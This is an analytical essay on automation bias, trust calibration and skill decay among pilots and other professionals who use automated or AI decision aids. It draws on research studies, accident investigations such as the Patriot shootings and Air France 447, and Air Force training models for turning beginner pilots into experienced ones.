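In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias and on complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a machine. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Among the airline pilots Mosier studied, the more experienced ones were more likely to miss failures, possibly because they had spent more years with automation that worked.

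Experience made more difference in a study of doctors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced (46 per cent against 20 per cent), but they still misclassified more than half of the images.

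Automation bias may also be weaker when people are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of those that found it paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Mosier's airline pilots showed the bias even though they were experts doing a familiar job. That may be because a flight simulator makes many demands on a pilot's attention at once, while someone reviewing a document can usually stop and look again.

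Horowitz and Kahn examined how people's knowledge of AI relates to their reliance on its advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A veteran pilot may know a great deal about air combat but only a little about AI, and these results suggest that such a pilot could trust its advice too much.

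Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their reliance on the advice more closely matched how reliable it was. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain the difference.

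Timing could also explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The public answered by mid-2023 at the latest, so by 2025 the cadets had had two more years to experience chatbots and their mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers, from a course in which 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. They were future Army officers identifying a target in a survey, so the result is weak evidence of how a pilot would respond while flying an aircraft under fire.

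### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. The crew sees the classification on a screen in a control vehicle and cannot see the aircraft itself.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British military's inquiry, the software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew saw a threat that appeared to be heading for them.

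They checked it by sending an electronic "friend or foe" signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one of the signals it could have used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not easily consult the wider air picture.

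The missile crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, covering weapons from around the world instead of the threats expected from Iraq. It also found that the Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

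The second shooting, on 2 April, began with a false track on the screen that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution since the Tornado's loss. An officer now ordered the launchers made ready. The crew meant only to prepare for a decision, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, before the crew could decide. Its missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

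Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made more likely by an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings. Automation bias only partly explains them. The crew that shot down the Tornado did try to verify the warning, but their check could not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with broken equipment, since neither would reply.

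The crew could have given more weight to how rare missiles were compared with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the war, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one mission in about 4,500 for a missile, there would have been as many false warnings as real attacks. The comparison is rough because many missions never came near a Patriot, but it shows why even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

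People have caught more alarming machine mistakes than these. *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate* (Barton and Chuprevich, 2022) describes how an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 with 99.9 per cent certainty. Operators worked out that its radar was tracking the rising moon. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He had minutes to think, knew the system was new, and found it odd that the Americans would start a war with only a handful of missiles.

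### Refusing good advice

Scepticism like Petrov's is dangerous when the machine is right. Algorithm aversion means trusting one's own judgement over an algorithm's despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

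The US Navy's investigation makes the case look less clear. The ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and transmitting a military one. The crew misread or misreported accurate data on their consoles, which is different from rejecting a clear recommendation. A better display might have prevented the error without any change in how much the crew trusted the machine.

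In the earlier worked example, a novice with the good aid would lose more accuracy by rejecting useful corrections than by accepting harmful ones. The novice was right 82.7 per cent of the time when accepting 80 per cent of the useful corrections and half of the harmful ones. Accepting only 40 per cent of the useful corrections would reduce accuracy to 69 per cent, while accepting every harmful one would reduce it only to 78 per cent.

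The result reverses when an enemy deceives the aid. If the aid is right only 40 per cent of the time, accepting fewer useful corrections lowers the novice's accuracy from 55 to 48 per cent, but accepting every harmful one lowers it to 37. No fixed amount of trust suits both missions, so the pilot needs some way to tell whether the aid is being deceived.

### Measuring trust in flight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which ran the AlphaDogfight Trials and later put AI agents into the X-62A, also tried to measure how much pilots trusted an AI flying their aircraft. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted an L-29 jet trainer with sensors that recorded the physical responses of the pilot in the back seat. A safety pilot in front moved the controls as the AI instructed, so it seemed to the pilot behind that the AI was flying.

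The pilot in the back had a battle-management task on a display. The researchers could record how often the pilot looked up to check what the aircraft was doing, on the theory that a pilot who trusts the AI will keep working. This has an advantage over a questionnaire, because people's stated opinion of an aid may not match how much they rely on it. Skitka's students relied on their aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. But a pilot may also keep looking down because the task is difficult, or look up out of habit.

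To measure calibration, the researchers would also have to vary how well the AI flew. A pilot with calibrated trust would look up more often when the AI flew badly and less often when it flew well. DARPA described the aircraft and the method in 2021, but it does not appear to have published figures showing whether pilots did this. The programme's public results are mainly about how well the AI can fly.

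The US Air Force still has to work out how airmen and AI will work together in a formation, and public discussion is mostly about increasing trust. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported in September that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, covered a panel on defence against drones at an Air Force conference that month. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons maker Epirus, said trust is crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond. He expects humans to start in the loop and eventually move outside it.

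Hiatt's company sells such systems, though he has a point about the time available. But the Patriot crews trusted their system a great deal. An air force that wants to avoid another such accident must also teach people when not to trust the machine.

### Which remedies calibrate trust?

A remedy calibrates pilots' trust in the machine only if it helps them accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice, or reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. If they accept more of both, it has only raised their trust. Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire, which doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

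The best evidence for showing pilots the software's confidence comes from another simulator experiment on icing, in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall, and the other half saw its confidence in its current advice, updated as they flew. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. Because the experiment measured flying performance, it supports calibration much better than a rise in reported trust would.

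A confidence display helps only if the confidence it shows falls when the software's accuracy does. The Greenland radar reported the moon as a missile attack, with near certainty, because its designers had not allowed for the moon. An enemy who builds a convincing decoy will also try to make the software show high confidence. Confidence displays are therefore likely to work best for sensor noise and bad weather, which engineers can measure in advance, and worst for deception.

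Explanations have a weaker record. In an experiment on choosing an airport for an emergency diversion, pilots trusted the software more as it revealed more of its reasoning, but that alone does not show that they became better at spotting bad recommendations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, using members of the public and tasks such as judging the tone of product reviews. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so a fluent explanation of a bad recommendation may be worse than none.

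Some designers want the software to support the pilot's own reasoning before it recommends anything. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested this kind of continuous support with 32 professional pilots. It helped them think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. In their comments, the pilots preferred help gathering information quickly to being told what to do. This is consistent with Sarter and Schroeder's finding that wrong status displays do less harm than wrong commands. However, a pilot with a missile five seconds away has no time for this kind of reasoning.

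Making advice easier to check may matter more than explaining it. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were less likely to correct mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, or when they held favourable views of AI. The experiment didn't involve flying, but it suggests that a cockpit display should put the radar evidence beside the label "hostile" instead of two menus away.

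Telling people to check has little effect. Skitka's second experiment tested 144 students on the same simulator, alone or in pairs. Errors did not fall significantly when students had a second crew member, were told to verify every direction, or saw the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong directions on average, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. They missed just as many unannounced events, probably because nothing prompted them to look.

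Practice with failures has better support, though mostly outside aviation. In 2008, Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still did not check enough. More checking gives a person a chance to find bad advice, but it does not prove calibration, since the person can also waste time checking good advice.

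Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall also thinks simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). If the drones always perform well in these exercises, pilots will learn to trust them, and the first serious failure they see may be in combat. Instructors should make some drones fail without warning, in ways that resemble jamming and deception as well as breakdowns, and record whether pilots notice.

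Fighter squadrons already debrief after every flight, which could help pilots learn to catch the software's mistakes. A 2013 review by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that well-run debriefs improve performance by about 20 to 25 per cent on average, across many kinds of work. If the debrief also covered what the software detected, what it recommended and its confidence level, pilots could see when they were right to disagree with it and when they had rejected good advice but nothing bad happened.

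Nobody appears to have tested whether such debriefs calibrate pilots' trust in AI. The debriefs would need recordings from the aircraft, because Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tend to remember signs that were never there. In the same experiment, telling pilots they would have to account for their decisions made no significant difference, but those who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is a modest reason for optimism, though it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. A squadron could find out by comparing its pilots before and after several months of joint debriefs.

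## Does automation wear away pilots' skills?

A pilot who catches a machine's mistake may then have to take over the machine's task, possibly after months without practising it. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Critics argue that cockpit automation leaves pilots least prepared for a task when they have to take it over.

Automation could wear away pilots' skill at hand-flying, which is controlling the aircraft with the stick and throttle. It could also weaken the thinking that goes with flying, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or working out which instrument has failed. Fighter pilots could also lose the tactical judgement they need to decide, for example, whether to attack an aircraft or let it go. Most of the research comes from airlines, so it covers hand-flying and navigation much better than tactics.

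### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

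Physical skill fades without use, so a once-experienced operator may have become inexperienced after years of monitoring an automated system. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by controlling it and seeing the result. But operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

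Bainbridge distinguished losing skill from lacking an up-to-date picture of the situation. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over within seconds has no time for this and may struggle even if their skills haven't faded. Extra practice would not fully solve that problem for a pilot whose autopilot suddenly disconnects.

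She also considered computers that only give advice. She wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and that they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". A decision aid that leaves every choice to the pilot could therefore still weaken the pilot's judgement. Her final irony is that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in.

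Bainbridge's paper is an argument, supported by a few studies of operators. It does not measure how quickly skills fade or which fade first.

### Airline pilots without their automation

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They had kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had deteriorated significantly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but let automation do much of the work.

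In one study, 16 airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.) The group's hand-flying was still mostly sound. While descending towards the airport without either aid, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from 10 per cent of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2 per cent on autopilot. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

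The pilots did worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that follows a pre-programmed route, so the pilots had to use radio beacons and a paper chart. Almost all could still tune the equipment, but three descended below the minimum altitude, six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the approach, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

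The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify the fault. In one test, every airspeed reading was wrong. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two of these warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

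Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike, which people remember once they have learned it well, while cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. His team also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. This may mean that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their skills, or only that some people concentrate less well than others. Because nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, the study can't show how much ability they had lost.

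Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, used a harder test of hand-flying. In a simulator, 66 Boeing 737 pilots made an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. An examiner rated 22 per cent tolerable but weak, although all the pilots had just passed their regular licence check. When asked, 77 per cent said automation had made their hand-flying worse.

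Performance had no detectable relationship with total flying hours, but it did with recent practice. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily, and this practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation between pilots. But cause and effect could run the other way. Ebbatson notes that pilots partly choose how often to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may do so more often.

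Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, avoided some of this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. They randomly selected 126 pilots from a European airline, some flying short routes in the Airbus A320 and others flying long routes in the A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the experience of each group:

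| Group | Average flying hours | Average landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 3.5 |

In a simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before landing, and the pilots had to follow a radio beam down to the runway in gusty wind and low cloud. Long-haul crews flew less accurately than short-haul crews. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did, so a long-haul captain's 15,000 hours did not make up for landing only three or four times a month.

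The two groups flew different aircraft, which could explain some of the gap, although Airbus designs the two types to handle alike. Both types are highly automated, and the long-haul pilots had less practice mainly because a long flight includes only one landing. The study is therefore better evidence of the effects of lack of practice than of the effects of automation.

These results can be consistent with Casner's finding that hand-flying skills survive, because the studies used different standards. Casner counted large errors, such as straying 300 feet from an altitude, while Ebbatson and Haslbeck measured small deviations from the correct path. A pilot can become less precise without becoming dangerous. Casner called this "rustiness" and found the more serious errors in navigation and diagnosis.

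### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls (AIN, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). According to the French investigators' report, BEA's *Final Report* (2012), ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings began to disagree. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling.

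The co-pilots now had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, without reliable airspeed readings. One pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Neither connected the missing airspeed with the procedure for that failure, which is to set a known nose angle and engine power. The readings returned within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was close to a stall.

A stall warning sounded for almost a minute while the pilot kept pulling back. The airspeed readings then fell so low that the computers rejected them as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The captain returned to the cockpit but did not recognise the stall either. About four and a half minutes after leaving its cruising altitude, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard, according to AeroSafety World (2012).

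The accident fits Bainbridge's description closely. The automation handled the ordinary flying, then left the hardest part to a surprised crew who had no time to work out what was happening. But the accident is weak evidence of skill decay because, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the crew had never been trained to hand-fly at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Airbus and Air France also knew about the fault in the probes and had begun replacing them, but the European regulator had not made the change compulsory.

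Crews on earlier flights had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely. In Casner's experiment, false airspeed readings led nearly all of the pilots to trigger the stall warning, but 14 of the 16 then lowered the nose. This suggests that the Air France crew's response was unusual because they did not lower the nose after the warning.

The FAA has since tried to get airline pilots to fly by hand more often. In 2013 it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to allow this when conditions are suitable, because it had seen an increase in handling errors. A rule from the same year, which airlines had to follow by March 2019, requires simulator training in full stalls and in hand-flying without reliable airspeed. In November 2022 the FAA published *Flightpath Management*, a longer, non-binding guide that recommends practising manual flying in training and on ordinary flights.

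How pilots practise matters as much as how often. Casner and colleagues think a pilot who steers by hand but follows the flight director probably isn't keeping up the skill of reading the instruments. Steering by hand along a computer-generated route also gives no practice in navigation, which gave the pilots in their study much more trouble.

### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known measurement of how AI advice, as opposed to an autopilot, affects unaided skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, doctors used it or worked without it depending on the date of the examination.

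The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

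Doctors may have missed more because they had less time for each patient, though, rather than because they had lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI.

Doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. If they had lost skill, the software did not fully make up for the loss. But the later rates, both with and without AI, would also have fallen if the doctors were busier or the later patients had fewer adenomas, even without any loss of skill. The study did not include clinics that never adopted AI as a comparison.

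Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, much as pilots with automation bias miss what an aid doesn't report. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, but a pilot whose aid failed in combat would have no time to unlearn it.

AI advice can also teach, as it seems to have done for the customer-support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. The AI showed the agents good replies, which they could remember and reuse. By contrast, a doctor can see from a mark on a screen where to look, but doesn't learn how to search. A cockpit aid that labels a contact "hostile" without giving its evidence would probably teach a pilot just as little.

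### Fighter pilots and lack of practice

Fighter pilots can lose a skill even without automation. In 2018, the F-15E pilot Matthew Ross nearly failed a course for instructors because he had become poor at close-range dogfighting, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He had spent six months learning to lead larger formations and then six months supporting ground troops over the Middle East.

Ross had been flying throughout that year, so his experience suggests that a skill can fade while flying hours keep rising. This is one pilot's recollection, but it is consistent with Ebbatson's finding that recent practice at a task matters more than total hours. Automation could erode fighter pilots' skills in the same way. If AI handles some of the radar work or tactical planning on every training flight, pilots will get less practice at those tasks however often they fly.

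Squadron commanders review their pilots' training records once a month, and Ross says they often check mainly whether each pilot flew enough. He wants software to estimate how fast each pilot's skills fade and recommend what to practise. His company develops training software for the armed forces, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The software would need detailed performance records, which he says the Air Force lacked when he worked on its F-15E training.

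The airline studies don't apply equally to all military pilots. For *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training*, Scheff, Phillips and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than two dozen Navy and Marine pilots. They did not measure the pilots' skills, but they found large differences in how much automation their aircraft had. The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, can fly itself from take-off to landing. Many helicopters have very little automation, so their pilots still get practice at flying by hand.

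Tactical judgement may be at greater risk than hand-flying, but there is little direct evidence. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Fighter pilots practise landing on every flight, but they may never fight a modern air force, so nearly all their practice at outwitting an enemy comes from exercises. If an aid made the tactical choices in those exercises, pilots would lose practice that ordinary flying can't replace.

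### Does the loss matter?

Supporters of automation can reply that some old skills, such as combining sensor readings mentally, are no longer worth keeping. The US Navy has fitted its carrier jets with software that makes landing on a ship much easier, and in 2025 it stopped requiring most future fighter pilots to land on a carrier before earning their wings. If the software is reliable, pilots can practice tactics in the hours they used to spend on landings.

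The pilots in Casner's study struggled to navigate by radio beacons, but airline pilots rarely need to, because their navigation computers seldom fail. Military pilots can also lose satellite navigation over a whole region if an enemy jams it. An air force deciding which skills to let go should therefore consider what an enemy could disable, as well as how often the equipment fails on its own.

Simulators can preserve some skills and are cheaper than flying. Bainbridge thought a simple simulator was enough to teach the basic behaviour of a system, but that training fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that even programs on an ordinary computer may help maintain navigation and diagnostic skills. But the pilots in their experiment who had practised puzzling instrument failures in regular training did no better than those who had not. In an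 earlier study, Casner, Geven and Williams found that airline pilots handled emergencies well in the form they had practised, but less reliably when the same emergencies surprised them.

Instructors can't programme a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore suggested teaching people general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses to particular failures. For fighter pilots, instructors could switch off a different aid on each simulated mission without warning, and have an experienced pilot play an enemy who exploits the loss.

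The strongest reply is that automation has made flying safer even if it has weakened pilots' skills. Airbus's accident statistics show far fewer fatal accidents per flight for the latest generation of airliners, whose computers keep the aircraft within safe limits, than for earlier generations. Engines, weather radar and training improved over the same decades, so automation doesn't explain the whole decline. But if skill decay had cancelled out the benefits of automation, accident rates should not have fallen so far. The airliner record is less reassuring for combat, where an enemy may try to make the automation fail.

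Some automation takes away very little of pilots' practice. The US Air Force has fitted its F-16s with a system that predicts when the jet is about to hit the ground and takes control only if the pilot hasn't pulled up in time. The Air Force credits it with saving at least a dozen pilots. It acts for a few seconds in an emergency, so pilots still do all the ordinary flying. An aid that assesses every radar contact on every flight takes away much more practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and a squadron could similarly fly some of its training missions without the aid.

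## How do beginners become experts if machines do the beginners' work?

Pilots can keep up an old skill by flying some missions without an aid, but a beginner who has used the aid from the start may never have learned the skill. Fighter pilots learn by doing the simpler parts of the job for years alongside someone who can do all of it, and those parts are often the easiest to automate.

### How a squadron makes an experienced pilot

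On a typical flight, a new wingman holds formation, searches part of the sky and carries out the flight lead's plan. Much of the learning happens in the debrief. Mike Benitez, a former F-15E weapons officer who now works for the drone-software company Shield AI, says on the Mitchell Institute podcast that instructors trace each error to perception, decision or action. A wingman who shot at the wrong aircraft may have misread the radar, read it correctly and chosen badly, or chosen well and pressed the wrong switch. Each of these mistakes needs different practice. In a large exercise, the cause of a loss may come several minutes earlier, and finding it takes an experienced instructor.

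The Air Force calls the process of turning new pilots into experienced ones absorption, and a squadron can do only so much of it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Many Aircrew?*, squadrons need a mix of about 45 per cent new pilots and 55 per cent experienced ones. Lara works out what this requires of an F-16 squadron with 21 aircraft and 1.25 pilots per aircraft, where pilots stay for two and a half years:

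21 × 1.25 × 0.55 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 5.8

The squadron has about 26 pilots, 14 of them experienced. Nearly six of those 14 leave each year, so nearly six beginners must become experienced to replace them. A second calculation starts from the flying available. If each aircraft flies 14.62 times a month, beginners get 45 per cent of the flights and each beginner needs 208 flights, the squadron can produce about eight experienced pilots a year:

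21 × 14.62 × 12 × 0.45 ÷ 208 ≈ 8.0

The squadron has less room than this suggests. Lara's simulation of a similar squadron includes the instructors and supporting aircraft that training flights need. It produces 5.8 experienced pilots a year, and a new pilot takes 27 months on average to become a flight lead. Walsh, Taylor and Ausink (2019), in *Independent Review and Assessment of the Air Force Ready Aircrew Program*, found that defining experience by a number of flights might slow pilots' progress. But removing the 250-flight minimum from Lara's simulation raised output only to 6.1 a year, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

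Supervision is a tighter limit. Taylor, Moore and Roll (2000), in *The Air Force Pilot Shortage*, show what happens when a squadron takes in too many beginners. Suppose every flight pairs one experienced pilot with one beginner. If a fraction *f* of the pilots are experienced and the squadron averages *H* hours per pilot each month, each experienced pilot flies *H*/2*f* hours and each beginner flies *H*/2(1 − *f*). With an average of 17 hours, and 32 months as the normal time to become experienced at that rate, the results are:

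| Pilots in the squadron | Flight lead's monthly hours | Wingman's monthly hours | Months to become experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wingman per flight lead | 17 | 17 | 32 |
| Two wingmen per flight lead | 25.5 | 12.75 | Over 42 |
| Three wingmen per flight lead | 34 | 11.3 | 48 |

In the last row, each flight lead would have to fly more than 24 times in about 20 working days. The wingmen would still be a year short of becoming experienced when their three-year tours ended. In RAND's fuller model, which includes more kinds of training flight, beginners start to lose out when the experienced share falls below about 60 per cent.

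When squadrons have fewer experienced pilots, beginners gain experience more slowly, which lowers the experienced share further and makes the next beginners wait even longer. Taylor and colleagues calculated that if squadrons started out half experienced and 370 new fighter pilots arrived each year, the experienced share would eventually fall below 25 per cent. They found that sending 40 of the 370 to reserve units, where almost everyone is experienced, would roughly cancel the slowdown in beginners' progress. Planners came to call the problem "Pope syndrome" after a bad case at Pope Air Force Base in 2000.

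### If drones fly as wingmen

Collaborative combat aircraft could disturb this balance even if they fight very well. If drones filled one in four wingman positions in the squadron with one wingman per flight lead, and the flight leads flew no more than before, human wingmen would average 12.75 hours a month. At that rate, which is the same as in a squadron with two wingmen per lead, they would need over 42 months to become experienced. In Lara's second calculation, losing a quarter of the beginners' flights would reduce the maximum number of new experienced pilots from eight a year to six. The squadron needs nearly six a year just to replace the pilots who leave.

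Keeping jets for the wingmen would not be enough to restore their flying time, because wingmen also need an experienced pilot in the air with them. Flight leads would have to fly with human wingmen in addition to their flights with drones.

The one-in-four share is only an illustration, and an air force could use drones in ways that did less harm. If drones were added to a full human formation, wingmen would keep their flying hours. However, the flight lead would have to watch the drones as well as the wingman, and might miss the hesitation or poor lookout that an instructor would want to discuss afterwards.

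Drones could also play the enemy in training flights. In 2019 General Mike Holmes, then head of Air Combat Command, said that squadrons used 25 per cent of their flights to train pilots for new qualifications and another 40 per cent to support that training, according to Lara. If drones took over some of the supporting roles, human pilots could spend more time on advanced tactics. But wingmen also learn from supporting flights, so a squadron would have to choose which of them to give to drones.

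A more hopeful possibility is to put a wingman in charge of a drone. The wingman would practise giving orders and dividing attention years before becoming a flight lead, and Bassler expects pilots to need this earlier start in command. But a flight lead must also notice when a human wingman is confused, even if the wingman is too proud to admit it, and commanding a drone would not teach that skill.

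Benitez would start with one pilot and one drone doing basic tasks, then add a second drone. A squadron could use this to test training as well as tactics by recording how many useful flights its wingmen got and how soon they qualified as flight leads.

### If an aid makes the beginner's decisions

An aid can reduce how much practice pilots get even if they fly just as often. Suppose a wingman judges ten radar contacts on each of the 208 flights in Lara's calculation, making 2,080 judgements. If an aid takes over eight of every ten, the wingman makes 416 and would need 1,040 flights to reach the original total. These numbers are invented, and some judgements teach much more than others. But a squadron that counted only flights would see no difference between a pilot who had the aid and one who didn't.

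Walcutt, Bockelman and Spohn (2024), who work for the defence contractor SAIC, criticise the Air Force in *Applying Learning Engineering Process to Existing Military Training Programs* for treating a set number of flights as proof of readiness. They propose rating F-35 pilots on nine abilities, each with five levels. In decision-making, a pilot at the lowest level reacts without a plan. A pilot at the fourth level adjusts smoothly but has limited experience to draw on, and a pilot at the highest level combines experience with strategy and risk assessment.

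Such ratings would be more informative than a flight count only if examiners knew whether the pilot or the aid had made each decision. A good aid could make a beginner look like a much better pilot. To rate the pilot, the examiner would have to switch the aid off for part of the test or record the pilot's own decision before the aid gave advice.

The same idea could help with training. On a practice flight, the aid could wait until the wingman had labelled a contact before showing its own label and the evidence for it. The wingman would get both practice and quick feedback. In combat, the aid would show its label immediately, because identifying the contact correctly matters more there than practice.

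### Faster courses

The Air Force has also tried to shorten the training pilots receive before they join a squadron. Pilot Training Next began in Austin, Texas, in 2018 with 20 students, 15 of them officers. The students practised on virtual-reality simulators that they could use outside scheduled lessons, and flew the T-6, a turboprop trainer. Thirteen of the officers earned their wings after about six months, roughly half the usual time.

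Tremblay-Verreault reports that the project had positive results, but gives no figures for how its graduates did in later training. Halving the training time is impressive if they then flew as well as other new pilots. If they needed extra lessons in their first fighter, some of the training work had shifted to instructors who were already scarce. A fair comparison would also need to account for the attention students receive in a small experimental class.

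In 2020 the Air Force began using ideas from the project in a revised course, Undergraduate Pilot Training 2.5, which used more virtual reality and let students move more at their own pace. Simulators are less suited to the training that follows the course. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes them as too few, and not yet good enough to give pilots experience with bad weather, operations around airfields and unexpected events.

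Air Combat Command had another plan, REFORGE, which would let new fighter pilots practise tactics in a modern trainer that is cheaper to fly than a fighter. Holmes expected them to be ready to deploy seven months later than under the existing system but to become experienced five months earlier. Lara simulated the effect on an F-22 squadron by assuming that pilots would need fewer F-22 flights to be ready for each qualification, so the simulation cannot show whether the new trainer would make them learn faster.

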